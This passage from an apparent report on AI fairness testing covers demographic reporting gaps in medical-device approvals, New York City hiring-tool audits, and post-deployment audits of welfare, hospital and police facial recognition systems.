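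Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 devices from almost the same list in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024). They found that 3.6% of the summaries, or about 25, reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the sample. Harris, Desai and colleagues repeat this figure in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* (2026). It counts summaries that describe the sample, so it shouldn't be read as the share of devices tested for racial differences.

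Reporting to the FDA has improved. In Lin and colleagues' data, the share of devices with results by group rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards. The FDA issued recommendations on transparency and bias in 2021, but the comparison can't show that they caused the change. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, with sex data available for 43.5% and race or ethnicity data for 15.5%. Journal articles show no clear improvement. Walston and colleagues estimated that the odds of a study giving results by group rose by 4% with each year of publication, but the confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Manufacturer sponsorship made no detectable difference either.

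Less information is published in Japan. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the package inserts of the 20 radiology AI products that Japan had approved by the end of 2024. No insert gave all three of the test patients' age, sex, and nationality or ethnicity, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Three inserts reported performance by scanner brand. For example, a lung nodule detector found 69% of nodules on Siemens scans and 65% on GE scans. No insert gave separate results for men and women. The manufacturers that reported results by scanner brand evidently knew how to test subgroups and thought that scanners mattered to buyers.

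The reviews differ in what they can establish about a missing test:

| Review | What the researchers read | Results by group | What a gap in the documents shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 published studies | 83 studies | No published result; the researchers may have an unpublished one |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 FDA summaries | Not counted separately from patient numbers | No clinical study for 218 devices; unclear for 180 |
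| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA summaries | 60 devices | No result in the summary; the FDA may have seen one |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692 FDA summaries | The 3.6% refers to the make-up of the sample | No description in the summary |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 Japanese package inserts | None | No result in the insert; the regulator may have seen one |

Researchers are supposed to register a trial before it starts, so a trial register is another way to look for tests that never happened. An August 2026 count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared. In radiology, it found them for three of 1,059. This is good evidence that trials are rare, but only weak evidence about testing in general, because developers can run smaller tests without registering them.

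### New York City's hiring audits

Employers in New York City have to publish results by group. Under Local Law 144, the city's law on automated hiring tools, an audit must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. (For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.)

An auditor may use test data only when historical data from real applicants is too scarce. In examples from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer that has never used a tool may rely on test data, as may an agency whose six months of records are too few, but an employer with three years of adequate records may not.

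DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), leaves much to the auditor because it sets no threshold for statistical significance and no standard for test data. An employer that never asked applicants for their race or sex can also use test data. It can't use software to infer them, because the guidance forbids inferred data in a bias audit.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year searching for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which covers people the tool had already assessed. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9%.

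Some of the test data had no connection with applicants. Gerchick and colleagues describe auditing that used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores. If the sample is large, random scores will produce similar rates for every group, whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data gave exactly equal selection rates for all groups. The rule permits audits like these for a brand-new tool.

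#### Small groups and unknown applicants

Auditors may omit a category from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often do. Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing ratios were often for Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander applicants and American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this exception leaves out some of the groups most exposed to bias.

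A percentage is also a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to test. An auditor with 100,000 records may leave out a category of 1,900 people, even though that is enough to estimate a selection rate to within about 2.3 percentage points. But an auditor with 500 records must report a ratio for a category of ten people. A minimum number of people would work better. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that the 2% exception is in the city's implementing rules, not the law itself, so the department could presumably change it without new legislation.

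Applicants who don't give their race or sex are a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several they far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these unknown applicants could change each result by assuming that they all belonged to the group in question and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. If the tool selected s of the group's n known members and there are x unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate must lie between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

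The city's example has 250 applicants whose demographics are unknown. If all of them were women, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17, so the tool would still meet the four-fifths rule. For the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, the same 250 people could put the ratio anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84. The published figure of 0.789 therefore gives almost no information about how the tool treats them.

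Under this assumption, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 across the audits that reported the number of unknown applicants. The assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic make-up as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is still too much uncertainty for an employer to describe such an audit as proof that its tool is unbiased.

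The audits have almost nothing on disability or age, because the law covers sex, race and ethnicity, and nearly every auditor examined only those categories. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* adds that the population breakdowns in some published audits suggest the data may not come from New York.

#### Who publishes, and who checks

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts that Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from about 5% of them. The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to require an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, has an audit it hasn't posted, or never had one done.

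The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), could find out by asking, but it did little in the law's first two years. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

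DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, but the warning is about the department's work in general, which covers far more than hiring software. Better enforcement also would not change what the audits contain, because the law sets no limit on the impact ratio and requires no action when a tool does badly.

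### How pooling hides a disparity

DCWP's guidance lets an auditor combine records from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its records. Pooling produces larger samples, which auditors badly need for small groups, but it can also cancel out real differences.

Sarah Bana, an economist who studied the problem, gives the example of a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, in an interview with Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Here it is with invented numbers:

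| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 (group A) |
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 (group B) |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled audit shows perfect equality. Someone from group B who wants to work in finance gains nothing when the tool favors other members of the group for warehouse jobs.

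*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of masking in real data from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The data covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. In the pooled data, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, which is above 0.8 and agrees with an earlier analysis by the company's own researchers.

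Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Because they ran many tests, they applied a correction that kept the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to at most 5%. By that standard, 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These were often popular jobs, which received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group, another 40,833 applications would have gone forward.

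Sorting the positions into broad occupations wasn't enough to reveal the problem, because the combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

The applications date from before New York City began to enforce its law, and the reassuring pooled figures came from the vendor's analysis, so the study doesn't show that these tools passed a New York audit. But the city's worked example combines data from several employers in much the same way, and Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between pooled and position-level ratios. The study also doesn't establish whether the employers broke the law, since an employer can defend an adverse impact by showing that its selection method serves a business need. The data comes from a single vendor with an unusual method, so other hiring tools may have larger or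 smaller gaps.

Pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before an employer uses it, and outside researchers funded by the company confirmed this for the seven models they inspected. Gaps between groups still appeared among real applicants.

Testing each position separately again leads to small samples. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough applicants with a recorded race to test for an adverse impact on Black people. An average position received 2,404 applications. If its applicants matched the whole data set, about 86 would be recorded as Black and 342 as White. If the tool recommended 58% of the White applicants and 46% of the Black ones, the impact ratio would be just under 0.8, but a significance test would detect the gap only about half the time, even without correcting for testing hundreds of positions. An auditor should therefore publish both the pooled and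 the separate results, with intervals.

Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their group. If 80% of group A apply for warehouse jobs and the rest for finance jobs, while group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 52% for A and 28% for B, an impact ratio of 0.54. Separate results for each job would show that the tool recommends both groups at the same rate.

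Readers of the New York audits usually can't separate the pooled data by job or employer. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits, and they often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue posted reports with many identical figures, probably from one shared analysis. Such a report may contain little or no information about the employer that posted it, even though employers often set their own cut-off scores.

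Combining the stages of a hiring process has a similar effect. In *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, women made up 51.5% of people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But at the shortlisting stage, the auditors found an impact ratio between the sexes of 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

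### Language models

Developers of large language models publish test results in system cards or model cards, documents that accompany a new model. In 2025, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both included scores on BBQ, the template test for stereotypes. A BBQ score measures what a model assumes about older people, for instance, when it answers a question about them, but not whether older people get worse answers when they use the model. To measure that, a developer would need test cases from older users, or at least prompts written the way they write.

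Results by language come closer to measuring how well a model serves different users. GPT-5's system card gave separate scores on a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but the exam didn't test whether the model refuses dangerous requests in those languages. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro covered safety in several languages, but combined the results into one figure for the change since an earlier model. If a test covers 20 languages equally and the rate of unsafe answers rises from 2% to 12% in just one of them, the combined rate rises by only half a percentage point.

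Government institutes have tested model safety in individual languages. In 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with partners from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm.

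In the exercise, a language model judged the answers and people also reviewed them. The automated judge's reliability varied between languages, so an auditor who relied on such a judge alone could mistake its errors in Telugu for a weakness in the model under test, or miss a real weakness.

Both models were already publicly available to download, so this wasn't a pre-deployment test. The sample for each language was also modest, with about 120 prompts per type of harm if they were spread evenly. Even if a model answered all 120 safely, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 2.5%.

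## What have audits of deployed systems found that earlier tests missed?

Published tests before deployment seldom compare groups, so faults are often found only when someone examines a system already in use. Four systems have enough documentation to compare earlier and later tests: a child-welfare model in Latin America, a hospital tool in Brazil, a welfare model in Amsterdam and the facial recognition software that British police use. Missing test data explains only some of the faults. In other cases, the records existed but nobody had used them to compare groups.

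### A child-welfare model in Latin America

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe an audit their organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020 for an unnamed government ministry. The ministry's model uses 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census and criminal records, and its data covers 3.9 million children. Each month, the model gives local offices in pilot areas a list of children to look at first and suggests an alert for those with the top 5% of scores.

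The model's main test result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of children, one whom the authorities separated from their family and one whom they didn't, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94% of the time, not that it is right about 94% of children.

The auditors found that, at the score that triggers an alert, the model detected 73% of the children who were separated from their families. About 3 in 1,000 children are separated, so a group of 100,000 would include about 300 separations. The model would raise 5,000 alerts for this group, detecting 219 of the separations and missing 81. The other 4,781 alerts would be for children who stayed with their families.

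Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of separations inflates the 0.94, but an AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, and the two figures are compatible. A model with an AUC of 0.94 and bell-shaped scores would catch about 70% of separations if it flagged 5% of children. Their practical warning is still right, because a caseworker who reads 0.94 as "94% accurate" may dismiss a child the model missed. The ministry needed only a different calculation, not new test data, to discover this.

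Missing test data does explain another of the faults. The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, out of both the training data and the test data. The model scored these children every month anyway, so neither the 0.94 nor the 73% applied to them. The audit didn't fill this gap. The auditors calculated their figure for ages 14 to 17 from the model's own test data, so it presumably describes only 14- and 15-year-olds.

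The model rated children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as it did foreign children. The auditors suspect that many migrant children are missing from the records because they have no national identification number. If so, no test on those records could show how many at-risk migrant children the model overlooks.

The developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children received higher predicted risk anyway. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and Eticas concluded that the model worked in practice as a poverty detector. These comparisons look at predictions rather than errors, so they don't show on their own that the scores were wrong.

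The most serious fault was in the test oracle. The developers considered five outcomes for the model to predict and chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families because it was the easiest to predict. Many children whose rights are severely abused never enter such a programme, sometimes because it has no room or because their case never reaches the agency. More records of the same kind would have made the test more precise, but it would still have measured the wrong outcome.

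Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The July 2026 account doesn't name the country, so outsiders can't check the figures or find out whether the ministry fixed anything.

### Robot Laura in Brazil

Robot Laura, a real counterpart of the hospital alert tool, uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs over 24 hours to warn staff that the patient may soon deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas audited it for the Inter-American Development Bank, and the full audit came out in 2021.

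Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't describe any earlier test by sex or age. They say the institutions behind the systems they examined hadn't identified the problems, and that in several cases nobody had run the relevant analyses.

The auditors used 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil. The model predicts death in hospital and is designed to predict too many deaths so that it misses few. It flagged 31.2% of men, of whom 17.4% died, and 26.2% of women, of whom 12.3% died. Its miss rate was 5% to 6%.

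The largest difference was between younger men and women. Among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the men and 39.3% of the women died. The miss rate for women in this age group was also 1.43 times the auditors' comparison rate, above their limit of 1.25. The auditors recommended warning staff that the tool underestimates the risk to these women.

The first result is probably not due to chance, since about 44 flagged patients of each sex would be enough to detect such a large gap. But the gap may partly reflect a lower death rate among young women, which would make more of their alerts false even if the tool detected risk equally well in both sexes.

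The higher miss rate matters more for patients' safety, but the evidence for it is weaker. Between 12.3% and 17.4% of the patients died (354 to 500 people), and the tool missed 5% to 6% of these deaths, or only about 18 to 30 in the whole data set. These were divided between both sexes and several age groups, so probably only a handful were young women. One or two fewer missed deaths among them could have brought the ratio within the limit.

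The hospital had already recorded each patient's sex, age and outcome, so missing data doesn't explain why this came out so late. A lack of data from the other hospitals does limit what anyone can say about them. Each hospital's medical team negotiates its own thresholds for the vital signs, so the tool may treat young women better or worse elsewhere.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its system, Smart Check, much more thoroughly. The model picked out welfare applications for investigation. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age.

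The city first tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The journalists behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* obtained the results by group. They show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
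|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western nationality to be wrongly flagged.

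The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

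In 2023 Amsterdam ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's entry dates it from April to July. The bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but was no better at choosing them. The city ended the project that November.

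The first test used real applicants whose nationality and gender the city knew, so a lack of records from the affected groups can't explain the reversal. Lighthouse Reports found the cause hard to identify. The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

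Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear in about one pilot in 13. The new weights may also have overcorrected once the mix of applicants changed. The labels may have contributed too, since the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective.

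Lighthouse Reports also found a bias that the city hadn't tested for. Full-time parents were more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged even before the change in weights, and the gap grew afterwards. The city later said it hadn't looked at whether applicants had children, although the journalists' figures came from the city's own records.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women. Outsiders can't check this from the figures the city released, which cover eight groupings but no combinations of them. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests. They couldn't fully reproduce some of their earlier results.

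The city went back to using caseworkers. In its own earlier test, they had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

### Facial recognition in British policing

British police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, while retrospective systems compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with stored custody images. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has tested both.

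#### Live recognition and the seven false matches

*Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reports that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from American tests that their algorithm performed well. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) did not test it under street conditions until 2022. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge points out that the Metropolitan Police had held ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019. Those trials used an older version of the software and a match threshold of 0.55, lower than any the NPL later tested, so we can't use the NPL's results to determine exactly how the trials treated each group.

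Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes the test. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, with some police cadets. They walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times. The laboratory then compared the footage with 178,000 custody images, about 20 times as many as any real watchlist had contained, because a normal one would have produced too few errors to compare. Even so, few people were falsely matched:

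| Match threshold | Asian | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 (default) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.60, with looser face detection | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | 33 |
| Share of walks past the cameras | 26% | 29% | 45% | 100% |

Mansfield concluded that false matches were equitable at 0.60 and above, and the Metropolitan Police continued to use the system on that basis. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports that Pete Fussey, a professor who has studied the force's use of the technology, objected that the force's claims rested on "just seven false matches".

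The NPL's own document supports the objection. Its criteria count a system as equitable if the difference between groups isn't statistically significant, although a small sample can't show equal treatment. The seven people also don't look like a random selection. None was White, and all were aged 21 to 30, an age group that made 26% of the walks. If each group had been falsely matched in proportion to its walks, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 1.5%, and the chance that all seven would be aged 21 to 30 is about one in 12,000.

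The age difference would still be significant after a correction for the few comparisons in the table. The laboratory may have compared each person's rate of false matches instead, which is less likely to detect a difference when a few people cause most of the errors. In any case, the counts at 0.60 are poor evidence that the system treats groups equally.

The same problem affects the results for how often the system recognised people on the watchlist. It recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%. The p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so this too counted as equitable. The 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 13 percentage points, so an equivalence test with a 5-point margin would give the verdict "insufficient information".

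In October 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported on a year of using live facial recognition on the streets, in which its cameras had scanned more than three million people. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce a result that uneven only about 1% of the time. The algorithm may be responsible, but the watchlist could also contribute. False matches tend to be between people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will produce more false matches for Black passers-by.

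#### Searches of the national database

The evidence is much clearer for the Police National Database, which ran on a 2020 version of software from the company Cognitec. Officers search the database about 25,000 times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software on images of 401 people from the 2022 study. When the person in the photograph was also in the database, the best match was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A test set of only such searches would have made the system look almost perfect.

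The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database, so any match was an error. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match for 0.04% of White people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Among Black people, the false match rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At a threshold of 0.7, the rate rose to 72% for Black women, compared with 8% for White men. Unlike the live test, this test produced enough errors for a convincing comparison.

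People whose custody photographs come up as false matches are at risk, because police may treat them as suspects. They tend to belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph.

A lack of test data can't explain the delay from 2022 onwards, because the laboratory already had the photographs it used in 2025. The police had known about the bias for more than a year before the government published the results in December 2025, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had complained that a measure to reduce the bias gave them fewer potential suspects, and they got it reversed. The data protection regulator, the ICO, wasn't told about the bias until the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

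The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for policing, said it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That result is reassuring only if the test produced enough errors to reveal a difference between groups. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026, police inspectors still found that the retrospective facial recognition system was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

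Neither NPL test measured how often the software falsely matches people of mixed or other ethnicity. Mansfield left them out of the comparisons to recruit more people from the three largest groups, which was a reasonable use of a limited budget.

### The audits nobody sees

Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for published audits of AI systems in use in the Global South, defined as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They counted only work by contractors or independent auditors, and found fewer than twenty audits and assessments from the past ten years, or between ten and fifteen by the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. For comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

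Some audits of deployed systems have uncovered serious problems. For example, court-ordered examinations in Buenos Aires showed that officials had used a system for finding fugitives to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. In India, three academic audits found that commercial face or speech recognition worked much worse for Indian users than Western benchmarks suggested.

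Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding. They argue that auditors' skills and numbers grow where someone pays for audits, and that no major funder of AI in these regions requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They want development banks and foundations to require one.

This is plausible, but the authors are largely assessing their own work, and their organisation would benefit if funders took the advice. Some of their evidence also points to other causes. Amnesty International couldn't complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was refused access. The child-welfare audit had funding and access but still went unpublished, as did another Eticas audit of a public employment system. To address this, the authors recommend that contracts guarantee publication before anyone knows the findings.

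Unpublished audits also make it impossible to work out how often tests before deployment miss faults. The audits that become known may be more alarming than average, because journalists and campaigners have little reason to write about a system that passed. But institutions can also withhold bad results. Of Eticas's child-welfare and Robot Laura audits, the more alarming one stayed secret. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the four cases show what kinds of fault earlier tests can miss, but not how common those faults are.

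Medicine had a similar problem with clinical trials. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, which found that the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% after researchers had to register trials in advance. A register of audits could at least show how many are never published.

### What pilots and monitoring add

A pilot tests a system on the people who turn up and with the staff who use it. The British inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a facial recognition match was a lead and not evidence, which a test of the software alone could not have revealed.

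Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". If she is right, someone has to be exposed to a fault before anyone can find it. In Amsterdam's experiment, a flagged applicant could be asked for bank statements or visited at home unannounced. In March 2022, a council that included benefit recipients had asked the city to abandon the experiment, but the city went ahead.

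The hospital example shows how much harm a small group can suffer. A hospital that sees one deteriorating patient from group B a year would need well over a century of monitoring to tell a 20% miss rate from a 10% one. If 200 such hospitals used the tool, it would miss about 40 of their roughly 200 deteriorating group B patients in a year, 20 more than if it worked as well for group B as for group A.

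The hospitals could get much of the same evidence more safely by running the tool silently, recording its alerts without showing them to staff, and later comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients. Amsterdam's first test was similar, since the results had no consequences for applicants. A silent test can also give clearer results than live use, because staff who act on a correct alert may prevent the deterioration, which makes the alert look like a false alarm. But a silent test can't show how staff respond to the tool, so the hospitals would still need a live pilot afterward.

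Monitoring also depends on having outcomes to count. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that once a system is in use, the correct answers may arrive late or never. Errors can also be too rare to compare. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces in the trial and recorded one false match. The overall error rate is encouraging, but a single false match can't show whether the system treats groups differently.

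Whoever runs a pilot should therefore decide beforehand how many people to include, which groups to compare and what result would end it. After the bias reappeared in Amsterdam, the project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but the elected official in charge stopped the project.

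## Can auditors collect the missing data?

For some AI systems, anyone can supply a test case in a few minutes. An auditor can pay people from a small group for photographs to test facial recognition software, or for recordings to test a voice assistant. The auditor also knows the correct answer for each test case, because they know who is in the photograph or which sentence the person read aloud. Test cases for the hospital's alert tool are much harder to collect, because the auditor has to wait until enough patients from group B deteriorate.

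### Gender Shades

In 2017, the standard test sets of faces included few dark-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, had 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin and Finland, Iceland and Sweden for lighter skin, and chose all six partly because their parliaments had a high share of women. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers called the three darkest "darker" and the rest "lighter". About 271 of the politicians were darker-skinned women.

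Buolamwini and Gebru then tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as female or male. It mislabelled these shares of each group:

| Software | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
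| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate differently, as the share of the software's "female" or "male" answers that were wrong. But the figures for the groups add up to the overall rates only if they are shares of the actual women and men.)

A less balanced test set would have hidden much of this. If the test set had matched IJB-A's mix of people and each group's error rate had stayed the same, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5%.

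The African portraits were generally lower in quality, which could have caused some of the errors. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistently good and a fifth of the members had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates, at 24% to 36%. This is good evidence that picture quality wasn't the main cause, although the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women. All the portraits were posed, so the software would probably make more errors on everyday photographs.

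The three companies soon released new versions, which Raji and Buolamwini tested on the same portraits in 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5%. Public criticism probably prompted the improvement. But Buolamwini and Gebru had put the portraits online, so the companies could have tuned their software to those faces. The new figures may therefore overstate how much it improved on other faces.

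Buolamwini and Gebru could build their test set cheaply because government websites had already published the portraits under open licences. Most people have no official portrait, and researchers had usually copied their photographs from the web without asking, a practice that has since drawn heavy criticism. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 image sets that researchers had used to test fairness. Only four mentioned consent, and their creators had withdrawn seven of the 27. IJB-A is no longer available either.

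### Paying people for photographs

In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang says that companies checking for bias often had to use public images that researchers had collected without proper consent or pay. She led a team, mostly at Sony AI, that built a replacement called the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Outside suppliers recruited the participants, who could each send up to ten photographs, including old ones.

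The median participant received 12 times the local minimum wage for the time the task took. That answers the complaint that data collectors underpay people, but exploitation is still a concern because someone who badly needs money may accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, and more than 70% of the images came from lower-middle-income countries. Sony tried to limit the financial pressure to take part by forbidding suppliers to reward participants for recruiting others.

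#### Consent and withdrawal

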